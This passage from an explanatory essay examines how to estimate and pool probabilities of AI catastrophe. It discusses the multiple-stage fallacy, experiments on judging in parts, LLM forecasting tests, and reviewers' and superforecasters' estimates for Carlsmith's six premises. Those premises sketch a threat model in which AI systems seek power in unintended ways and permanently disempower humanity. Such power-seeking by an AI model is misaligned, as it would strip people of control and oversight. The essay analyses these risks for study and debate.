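Carlsmith also had a simpler explanation for his disagreement with Soares. He gave substantial weight to optimistic possibilities on many questions where Soares was more than 90% sure of the pessimistic answer, and the differences added up. The 1 in 2ⁿ argument cannot rule this out, because a forecaster who gives 50% out of habit submits the same number as one who has good reasons for it.

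Kaufman wanted to see more examples before people call the method a fallacy. His own example was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase. He reported that estimating each step works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can usually check its estimates against many customers, and forecasters of AI catastrophe can't check theirs that way. One comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Controlled experiments are better evidence than examples chosen by either side.

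### Starting from survival instead of catastrophe

Carlsmith's report also contains a positive version of his argument, framed in terms of survival. He wanted to counteract the low probabilities that people may give to any claim they see because they think scepticism is virtuous. Soares replied that the positive version did not address the number of stages, because catastrophe still required every premise to go badly while survival required only one to go well. Moderate uncertainty about six such premises gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival, so Soares was not reassured when Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe became a 95% chance of survival.

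Soares proposed comparing the report with an argument in which humanity survives only if several conditions hold. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not offer these numbers as his own estimates. He used them to show that the same cautious style of estimation could give a low or high risk of catastrophe, depending on whether catastrophe or survival was the outcome that required every condition to hold.

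Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. Humanity has some chance of surviving even if AI arrives within 20 years, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. This objection applies Yudkowsky's point about other routes to Soares's argument. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival is about 46%, roughly double the original figure.

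One reviewer of Carlsmith's report made the related complaint that asking how a catastrophe would happen encourages readers to think about whether a particular AI system, or set of systems, would disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that nobody deploys such a system, however many developers there are. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would is 64%. Real developers share methods and learn from each other, so their chances are not independent, but a reader who imagines only one of them will still underestimate the total risk. The reviewer recommended starting from the stable, safe situations humanity might reach and asking how likely it is to reach one.

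Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a point where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. The reviewer accepted that those were outside the report's scope, but maintained that even estimating the risk of an obvious catastrophe requires knowing which situations would be stable.

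### A disputed estimate of 2.6%

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led to another argument about stages. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that the estimate contained all three mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

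The blogger named five things that could prevent catastrophe, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance it does | Chance it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
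| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he had not committed it, since every estimate was conditional. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget that an argument with many steps is less likely to be right than any one of its steps.

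Harms's best objection is that the two alignment stages count the same reason for optimism twice, which makes the product too low. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed to make AI safe, yet the blogger's reasons for optimism there include directing the AI's drives by reinforcement learning, which is part of ordinary training. Harms suggested merging the two stages. This would not change the arithmetic by itself, since a 70% chance of success at each stage leaves a 9% chance that both fail, the same as a single 91% chance of success. But someone asked a single question about whether people will succeed in aligning AI might not answer 91%. If the answer were 70%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 8.6%.

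Harms had taken the second stage to be specifically about training on human feedback. He later added that the blogger may have meant ordinary alignment methods in general. If so, much of Harms's criticism of that stage could fail, but the objection about double counting would become stronger, because the third stage would add even less.

Harms mentioned other routes to catastrophe, including people using AI to commit atrocities, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and humanity gradually losing its influence. The blogger had given misuse a separate probability of 8%. His 2.6% is therefore a reasonable answer to a question about misalignment, but it would be a serious underestimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

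Harms also objected to the blogger's "outside view" of each step, which relies on general uncertainty instead of a detailed picture of the situation. Suppose someone estimates the chance that humanity survives superintelligence for a century by considering one year at a time. Knowing little about 2093, they might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year and use the same figure for every other year. This implies a 63% chance that superintelligence destroys humanity within the century. Hedging on each stage makes catastrophe look more likely in this case, because humanity has to survive all 100 stages.

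His objection to the fourth stage uses the method he criticises. For a near miss to save humanity, he argued, the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the blogger's own remark that five steps, each with an 80% chance, have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Replacing 60% with 33% would raise the total to about 4.3%. But the five steps are surely correlated, since an AI frightening enough to unite people would also make a ban easier to pass, so his argument has the weakness that Yudkowsky described.

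Harms would keep only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might still turn out fine. The blogger's figures imply a 97% chance that, once people have built superintelligent agents, misaligned AI will not kill or disempower everyone. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5% at that point is overconfident or uninformed. With two stages, the blogger has to defend the 97% directly instead of deriving it from four more modest numbers, though this doesn't settle who is right.

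### Consequences for pooling

The multiple-stage fallacy concerns how forecasters arrive at their numbers, so a group cannot avoid it just by averaging totals. If five developers all assign 50% to each of six stages, both pooling methods give 1.6%. If the right figure was 70% for each stage, the pooled estimate should have been 11.8%.

Hedging can affect bottom-line pooling more than stage pooling. Suppose a pessimist gives each of three stages a 95% chance and an optimist gives each a 5% chance. To avoid sounding overconfident, both move their estimates halfway to 50% before multiplying them.

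| | What they believe | What they report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimist, each stage | 95% | 72.5% |
| Optimist, each stage | 5% | 27.5% |
| Pessimist's total | 85.7% | 38.1% |
| Optimist's total | 0.01% | 2.1% |
| Bottom-line pooling | 42.9% | 20.1% |
| Stage pooling | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Hedging lowers the pessimist's total much more than it raises the optimist's, so the average of their totals falls by half. Stage pooling gives 12.5% with or without hedging because the average for each stage stays at 50%. That consistency doesn't make 12.5% a better estimate, since averaging by stage discards the pessimist's high total even without hedging.

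Bottom-line pooling leaves forecasters free to correct the problem. Soares got 69% from six stage estimates and 77% from three, but his actual probability of catastrophe was above both, and he could submit that higher figure. With stage pooling, the group would use either the six estimates or the three, depending on which list of stages it had chosen, and would lose any risk outside those stages. A longer list would also give pessimists more chances to hedge.

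A group could ask each developer for an overall estimate before asking for stage estimates, then ask for an explanation if the overall estimate differs from the product of the stages. A developer whose overall estimate is 20% but whose stage estimates multiply to 2% may have forgotten a route to catastrophe, hedged at several stages, or realised that the first answer was too high. The group should replace the 20% with the 2% only in the last case.

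## Experiments on judging in parts and judging directly

### Averaging before or after combining the parts

A group that estimates an unknown quantity from its components can also pool in either order. It can average members' probabilities for each component and then combine the averages, as in stage pooling, or combine each member's own probabilities and then average the results, as in bottom-line pooling.

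Pooling overall estimates can keep more probability on extreme values than pooling estimates of each component. Suppose two people estimate how many dogs a country has by multiplying its households by the dogs per household. One is sure of 1 million households with 0.2 dogs each, and the other is sure of 4 million with 0.8 dogs each. Pooling their totals splits the probability evenly between 200,000 and 3.2 million dogs. Pooling each component before multiplying leaves a quarter of the probability on each of those totals and puts the other half on 800,000, which combines one person's households with the other's dogs per household. If people are too sure of their own figures, a group is safer with the more spread-out answer, which here comes from pooling the totals.

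The example shows how the two answers differ, but not which is more accurate. Experiments on judging in parts mostly test people one at a time, so they show whether one person judges better that way, which is a separate question.

### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School three or five questions about quantities, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half of the students answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, and the researchers calculated the overall estimates from their answers. For tobacco, the smaller questions covered the population, the percentage of people who smoked, how much they smoked, how many cigarettes make a pound and how much tobacco the country exported.

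The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true figure divided by the smaller. A perfect answer has a ratio of 1, and an answer too high or too low by a factor of five has a ratio of 5. In one group of students, the median ratio on the tobacco question was 103 for direct answers and 2.1 for answers worked out in parts. Across all the groups, 64% of the direct answers to that question were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those worked out in parts. Judging in parts was significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and very slightly less accurate in one.

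These students had help that AI developers would not have, because the researchers had chosen parts that people knew something about. In a side test, 11 students who divided two of the problems into parts themselves did worse than 11 who were given the parts, though the difference could have been due to chance.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later found that the benefit depends on the question. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and gave them ten problems, four with small answers and six with answers in the millions or billions. The table shows the geometric mean error ratios.

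| Quantity | Direct | In parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
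| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Working in parts reduced error for five of the six large quantities but increased it for three of the four small ones. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median gain of about fourfold for the large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe this gain as approximately 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead.

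People have little feel for very large numbers. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the error. Dividing the problem lets people work with more familiar numbers. This didn't help with the question about Argentine immigrants, because people disagreed as widely about each part as about the total.

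MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should judge in parts when the total is hard to judge, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts do not all run in the same direction. If someone's estimates for two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With three such estimates, it is 73% too high.

AI catastrophe meets the first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the others. People may not find it easier to judge whether safeguards would stop a misaligned system than to judge the overall risk, and a developer who is too optimistic about alignment may well be too optimistic about safeguards. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that tiny probabilities may also count as extreme values, such as the one in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year. Dividing the problem might therefore help people who would otherwise have to choose between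 one in a million and one in a billion, but an estimate such as North's 12% is not extreme in this way.

### Random errors in probability estimates

An experiment closer to risk forecasting is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), by Kleinmuntz and colleagues. They gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions and compared direct probabilities with ones built from a related event. To judge A, a student considers a related event B and estimates three probabilities, which combine as follows:

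P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

In two experiments, students using this method gave more accurate probabilities, and their answers were more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors and makes overly extreme probabilities less common.

The experiment supports considering hidden factors, such as how hard alignment is, more than it supports multiplying through long lists of stages. The formula takes a weighted average of two conditional probabilities, so the answer always lies between them. A developer uses it when estimating the risk if alignment is hard, the risk if it is easy, and how likely each case is. When required stages are multiplied in a chain, however, each new stage lowers the total unless its probability is 100%.

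The explanation in terms of random error comes from a model in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, by Ravinder and colleagues. It treats each estimate as a person's underlying opinion plus a random error, and relates the error in the combined estimate to the characteristics of its parts. The idea is easy to work through for one related event. Write q for the probability of B, and x and y for the probabilities of A with and without B. If each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation s (roughly, its typical size), the variance of the combined estimate is approximately

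s² × (q² + (1 − q)² + (x − y)²).

The first two terms are small when B is about as likely as not, because the errors in x and y then partly cancel. The last term is small when B has only a modest effect on A. Suppose each error is typically 10 percentage points and B has a 50% chance. If A has a 50% chance with B and 30% without it, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 7 points. With chances of 80% and 10%, it is about 10 points, so judging in parts takes more work but is no more accurate than a direct estimate with the same typical error.

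The same reasoning applies to a chain of stages. Three estimates of 50%, each with an independent error of 10 points, give a product of 12.5% with a typical error of 4.4 points. Multiplying the stages is more accurate than estimating directly only if the direct estimate would be off by more than 4.4 points. If the person is instead 10 points too high on every stage, the product is 21.6%, and if they are 10 points too low on every stage, it is 6.4%.

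When errors are independent across stages, the two pooling methods perform about equally well for a group. If five forecasters share the underlying opinion above, the typical error is 1.9 points with stage pooling and 2.0 points with bottom-line pooling. The methods differ more if each forecaster is equally likely to be 10 points too high at every stage or 10 points too low at every stage. Over many such groups, bottom-line pooling averages 14.0% and stage pooling 12.8%, while the right figure is 12.5%. In this case the covariance across forecasters comes entirely from error, and stage pooling removes most of its effect.

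That is a real argument for stage pooling, but it assumes that pessimism is random error. Carlsmith and Soares could each give reasons for disagreeing, and at most one of them can be right about how hard alignment is. A group that treats such a disagreement as random error discards some of the little information in its members' overall estimates.

Working in parts does not always improve judgments. Henrion and colleagues obtained a less favourable result in 1993. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared forecasts made in parts with a control group's direct forecasts. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that dividing a problem can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or so numerous that people get tired.

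### Judging several events at once

Yudkowsky expects staged estimates to come out too low, but people who directly estimate the chance that several events will all happen often put it too high.

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people sets of three spinners and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop in the dark area. The true chance was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. In the simplest version of the 12.5% case, each spinner was half dark. Other people saw the spinners presented as a lottery or as the risks from a hazardous waste site, where chemicals had to leak, someone had to be exposed, and the exposure had to cause illness.

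Fewer than half of the participants consistently judged the combined event to be no more likely than its least likely part. As a group, participants greatly overestimated the combined probabilities. Even those who followed the rule tended to overestimate the smallest combined probabilities.

Misreading the spinners could explain some of this, but Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found a similar bias after people had learned the separate probabilities from experience. In their first experiment, 29 students, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched a computer draw solid and striped marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing each type from one box and particular pairs from two boxes. On average, their estimates were 3 to 4 percentage points too high for single marbles and 17 to 18 points too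 high for pairs. More experience with the boxes helped students rank the pairs but didn't reduce this bias.

For most of the students, a weighted average explained the estimates for pairs better than multiplication did. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version that gives the lower probability 80% of the weight. For independent events with chances of 50% and 80%, this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, though the true chance of both is 40%. In a second experiment, people overestimated the pairs less when they had memory aids showing the separate probabilities.

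The marble experiment also offers some support for Yudkowsky's point about hedging. Three of the boxes contained 95%, 95% and 80% solid marbles, but the students' average estimates were 83%, 82% and 71%. Multiplying these averages, as stage pooling does, gives a 48% chance of drawing a solid marble from all three, compared with a true chance of 72%. For unlikely events, hedging makes staged estimates too high instead. The two boxes with 95% solid marbles each had a 5% chance of producing a striped one, which the students put at 24% and 27%. Multiplying those estimates gives a 6.5% chance of drawing a striped marble from both, compared with a true chance of 0.25%.

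These experiments also don't prove that direct estimates of AI catastrophe are too high. Fischhoff and Nilsson's group told people that the outcome required several independent events and asked them to combine the probabilities in their heads, but someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover may never think of it as a combination of events. The clearest practical lesson is that people who estimate in stages should write down the probabilities and multiply them with a calculator.

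### Tests with language models

Language models can cheaply answer the same question many times by either method. In an early test, niplav (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training data ended. In one prompt, niplav asked only for a probability. In the other, niplav told the model to list factors that were necessary and sufficient for a yes, estimate the probability of each factor given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities.

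The multiplied forecasts had an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for the direct ones. A log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. The result surprised niplav, who had given a 75% chance that direct forecasts would score better.

But the comparison was not a fair test of multiplication, because the direct prompt didn't let the model write any reasoning. The gain may have come just from thinking for longer, as niplav suspected. Also, about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve as no, so a method that lowered every probability could score better for that reason alone.

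In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models forecast 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. Compared with a plain request for a forecast, a prompt to decompose the event raised the score by 0.007, and a prompt to break the question into components, estimate each and combine them raised it by 0.008. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

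The average forecast was 46.0% with the event-decomposition prompt, 45.6% with the components prompt and 45.3% with the plain one. The first two prompts therefore did not generally push forecasts towards zero, although the models may not have multiplied the parts together.

Two more elaborate prompts made forecasts significantly worse. One told the models to start with a prior probability and update it on each piece of information, which raised the Brier score by 0.030. The other, written by expert human forecasters, asked for a few related statements, the odds of the event if each were true, and then a final forecast. It raised the score by 0.023. This prompt didn't ask for the probabilities of the related statements or the odds of the event if they were false. The models therefore had no sound way to combine the conditional odds, whereas stage pooling has a definite formula for doing so.

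A newer system improved its forecasts by answering smaller questions first, without multiplying the answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five informative subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read this work before giving its own probability for the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time.

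The gain came from better calibration: events given a 30% chance, say, happened closer to 30% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Some of the improvement may have come from the system doing extra research, and doing it at least two days after the original research. Still, the method resembles a sensible procedure for AI developers, in which each developer studies the stages but submits an overall judgment. The result therefore supports thinking about the stages, but it isn't evidence for pooling their probabilities.

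*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a more mechanical system. An AI agent starts with a base probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each relevant circumstance. A base probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If one circumstance doubles the odds and another triples them, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%. The circumstances can raise or lower the forecast, unlike a list of required stages, which can only lower it. The calculation assumes that the circumstances are independent once the outcome is known, so if two news stories report the same fact, the agent will count it twice.

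All of these methods depend on choosing useful smaller questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name in advance the subquestions on which their own forecasts would disagree. The study collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus events and nine for each of 59 college basketball games. The questions the models named matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would have. For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

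The model that named the questions had not seen the evidence used in the Metaculus forecasts, but it had read all the scouting reports used in the basketball forecasts. Reber and colleagues did not test whether better subquestions lead to more accurate forecasts. But if people have the same difficulty, a committee that fixes its stages before hearing anyone's reasoning may miss what its members disagree about.

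### From known answers to a rare catastrophe

Almanac questions have answers that researchers can look up, which makes them good for studying arithmetic and random error. They are less useful for testing the main worry about stage estimates, that people don't update enough on the assumption that earlier stages have happened. Someone estimating tobacco production doesn't have to imagine that several surprising things have already happened. The experiments with spinners and marbles don't test this worry either, because their events are independent.

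Short-range forecasts are closer to the real task, and testing them need not take many people or much time. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, answering randomly chosen questions in stages. Such a test could reveal a large difference between the methods on ordinary questions.

A group would learn much less from such a test if the events were rare. Suppose many unrelated events each have a true chance of 6.2%, and one method gives 6.2% for all of them while another gives 3.6%. The better method's expected squared error is only 0.0007 lower per event, but the difference between the methods varies by chance by about 0.0125 from event to event. The group would need about 1,400 events for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual size of chance variation in an average. Test designers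 also tend to avoid rare events. Bosse and colleagues list a non-extreme base rate among the main qualities of a good question.

Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) describe a similar problem with nuclear waste in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*. Regulators turn to expert judgment about waste repositories, they explain, because the timescales and distances are too large for anyone to collect enough data. To assess the quality of expert judgment, they looked for evidence in fields where researchers can compare judgments with outcomes, including medicine and weather forecasting. That evidence can reveal common mistakes, but forecasting rain well doesn't show that someone can judge a repository thousands of years from now, or an AI system that nobody has built.

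Winkler and colleagues also recommend checking that a clairvoyant who could see the future could answer each question without asking for more information. "Will the system be misaligned?" fails this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which aims or behaviour count. A question about the overall probability can fail it too if "catastrophe" is vague, but stage pooling requires a clear definition for every stage.

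Even well-defined stage estimates may never be scored. If dangerous capability does not arrive, nobody learns whether North's 50% for misalignment or South's 10% was closer. Out of North's 1,000 futures, forecasters could test the misalignment estimate in 800 and the safeguards estimate in only 400, and 120 of those 400 end in catastrophe.

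## AI catastrophe forecasts that were collected both ways

Carlsmith's report gives the best-known stage-by-stage estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave their own probabilities for its stages, and most of them also gave an overall probability of catastrophe. Both pooling methods can therefore be tried on the same people's beliefs.

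### Carlsmith's six premises

The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power. Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of the following would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

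1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage.
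5. Disempowerment (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's stage estimates multiply to 5.1%, which he gave as about 5%. He later raised his total to about 10%. Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) notes that he did not publish which stage estimates had changed. The new figure could therefore be used only for pooling overall estimates.

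### The reviewers' numbers

Nine of the 12 reviewers gave a probability for every stage and an overall probability. The table also includes Carlsmith's own estimates and the product of each person's six stage probabilities.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
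| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
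| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Mean | 62.2% | 68.5% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 84.9% | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| Median | 65% | 80% | 57.5% | 64% | 50% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Bottom-line pooling gives 12.7%. Stage pooling multiplies the six means and gives 5.6%, less than half as much.

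Daniel Kokotajlo accounts for about 2 points of the difference. His stage probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. In his review, he raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued for deferring at least a little to people more pessimistic than he is, so the higher figure may be a deliberate correction. Everyone else's total is close to the product of their stage probabilities.

The other 5 points come from covariance across forecasters. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are the only forecasters above the mean at all six stages, and they account for about 70% of the average product. Without Kokotajlo, bottom-line pooling would give 6.9% and stage pooling would give 4.2%.

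Totals are much easier to collect than full sets of stage probabilities, and all three reviewers missing from the table gave one. Soares used a shorter list of stages and gave a total of more than 77%. David Wallace gave no number for the last stage but gave a total of 2%, and a second anonymous reviewer skipped alignment difficulty and gave a total below 0.001%. Including all three, with Soares at 77%, raises the mean total to 15.9%. Stage pooling would have to leave them out or average different people at different stages.

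The reviewers' estimates were also not independent of Carlsmith's, because the reviewers were commenting on a report that contained his numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the three middle stages, though his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. If some reviewers kept a number because they had no strong reason to change it, the stage averages partly reflect Carlsmith's opinion rather than theirs.

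### Why medians reverse the order

The median stated total is 4.3%, while the stage medians multiply to 8.9%. So with medians, pooling the stages gives about twice the estimate that pooling the totals does, whereas with means it gave less than half.

A low estimate at one stage can divide a person's total by any amount, but a high one can raise it only a little. For incentives, where the median is 80%, an estimate of 100% raises a person's product by a quarter, while David Thorstad's 20% divides his by four. The anonymous reviewer in the table is above the median at three stages, but an estimate of 10% for high-impact failures brings the product down to 2.3%. Several reviewers give a low estimate like these, but at different stages, so the low estimates have little effect on the median at each stage. The product of the medians is therefore higher than most people's totals.

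The mean behaves differently because a few high totals can raise it a lot. Kokotajlo's 65% adds 6.5 percentage points to the mean of ten totals, whereas the median would be the same if he had said 35%. A rule that blocks a step when the risk is above 5% would allow the step if it used the median total, but would block it if it used any of the other three results (5.6%, 8.9% and 12.7%).

### Which estimates go together

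The reviewers' estimates are positively correlated for 12 of the 15 pairs among the six stages. The correlation is strongest between alignment difficulty and disempowerment, at 0.91 across the ten people. It is still 0.87 without Thorstad, whose estimates for both were extremely low. The correlation between incentives and high-impact failures is 0.63. The same two pairs stand out when log odds replace percentages and Soares's answers are included.

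General views about the world could explain both links. Someone who expects sudden jumps in capability has a reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that an AI could take over quickly. Someone who thinks institutions give in to strong incentives may expect companies to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly.

Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance to alignment being hard. His estimate for disempowerment is striking because it assumes that alignment is hard and that AI systems have done enormous damage, yet it is still only 0.5%. He may have had independent reasons for this low figure, since he was sceptical that any loss of power would be permanent. But it leaves little room for trusting the people who would by then have been right about both alignment and the damage.

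Ten people are too few to measure these correlations precisely. The reviewers' estimates for some pairs of stages, including timelines and incentives, are negatively correlated, so the reviewers cannot simply be divided into optimists and pessimists.

### The Good Judgment project

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. Ten of the 21 reviewers were also AI experts. The reviewers worked alone at first and submitted their forecasts in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their forecasts in a final round in May 2023.

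In the solitary round, 18 people gave a usable estimate for every stage and for the total. The table compares their results with those of Carlsmith and his nine reviewers.

| | Carlsmith and reviewers | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of stated totals | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Mean of individual products | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Product of stage means | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Median of stated totals | 4.3% | 0.25% |
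| Product of stage medians | 8.9% | 1.3% |

The superforecasters gave far lower probabilities of catastrophe, but the two methods differ in the same direction as before. Bottom-line pooling gives more than twice the probability that stage pooling does when using means, and about a fifth of it when using medians.

The May 2023 results do not fit this pattern. The stage medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their product is 0.2%, but the median total was 1%. The public spreadsheet has only medians for that round, so the cause is unclear. Some people may have raised their totals after the discussion without raising their stages to match. The newcomers may also have had different views from the original 21.

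In the 2022 forecasts, one superforecaster gave stage probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%. Another gave stage probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. These two people account for the whole difference between the superforecasters' mean total and their mean product.

Good Judgment's survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying the stages gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Of the 18 people, 13 stated a total that equals their product after rounding, four stated a higher total, and one stated a lower one. For those 13, the stated total adds no information to the stages, either because they found no conflict or because they just reported the product. The four higher totals differ in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but five differing cases are very few. One of those four people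 also gave two sets of forecasts, which Carlsmith averaged, so that person's product is not strictly comparable.

In May 2023 the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three stages, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. Their combined probability for the last three stages was about 50 times lower than his. The overall estimates don't show this pattern. Part of the difference on the last three stages concerns values, because whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith pointed out. The superforecasters' answers to that question in 2022 ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and averaging them mixes moral opinions with predictions about AI.

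In a separately worded question, Good Judgment asked whether, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, loss of control over it will make humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. The median was 6%, much higher than the six-stage total of 1%. Dividing that total by the 80% for timelines gives a risk of 1.25% once Carlsmith's systems are possible.

The stages may not explain this fivefold difference, because the questions differ in other ways too. The AGI question allows another 130 years and does not require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's path. Later deadlines can raise forecasts a lot. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI rose from 0.03% by 2050 to 0.38% by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also found that people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger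 disagreed less over longer periods. The definition of the technology matters too. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. Carlsmith thought the two forecasts were compatible but wondered whether the definitions differed enough to justify the gap.

Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view but did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record on other questions should count for events decades away. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to be wary of their AI forecasts. This is weaker evidence against their low estimates of catastrophe, because they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines and alignment difficulty. They were more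 optimistic about what would happen after powerful systems arrived, which depends on politics and institutions as well as technology.

### Froolow's simulation

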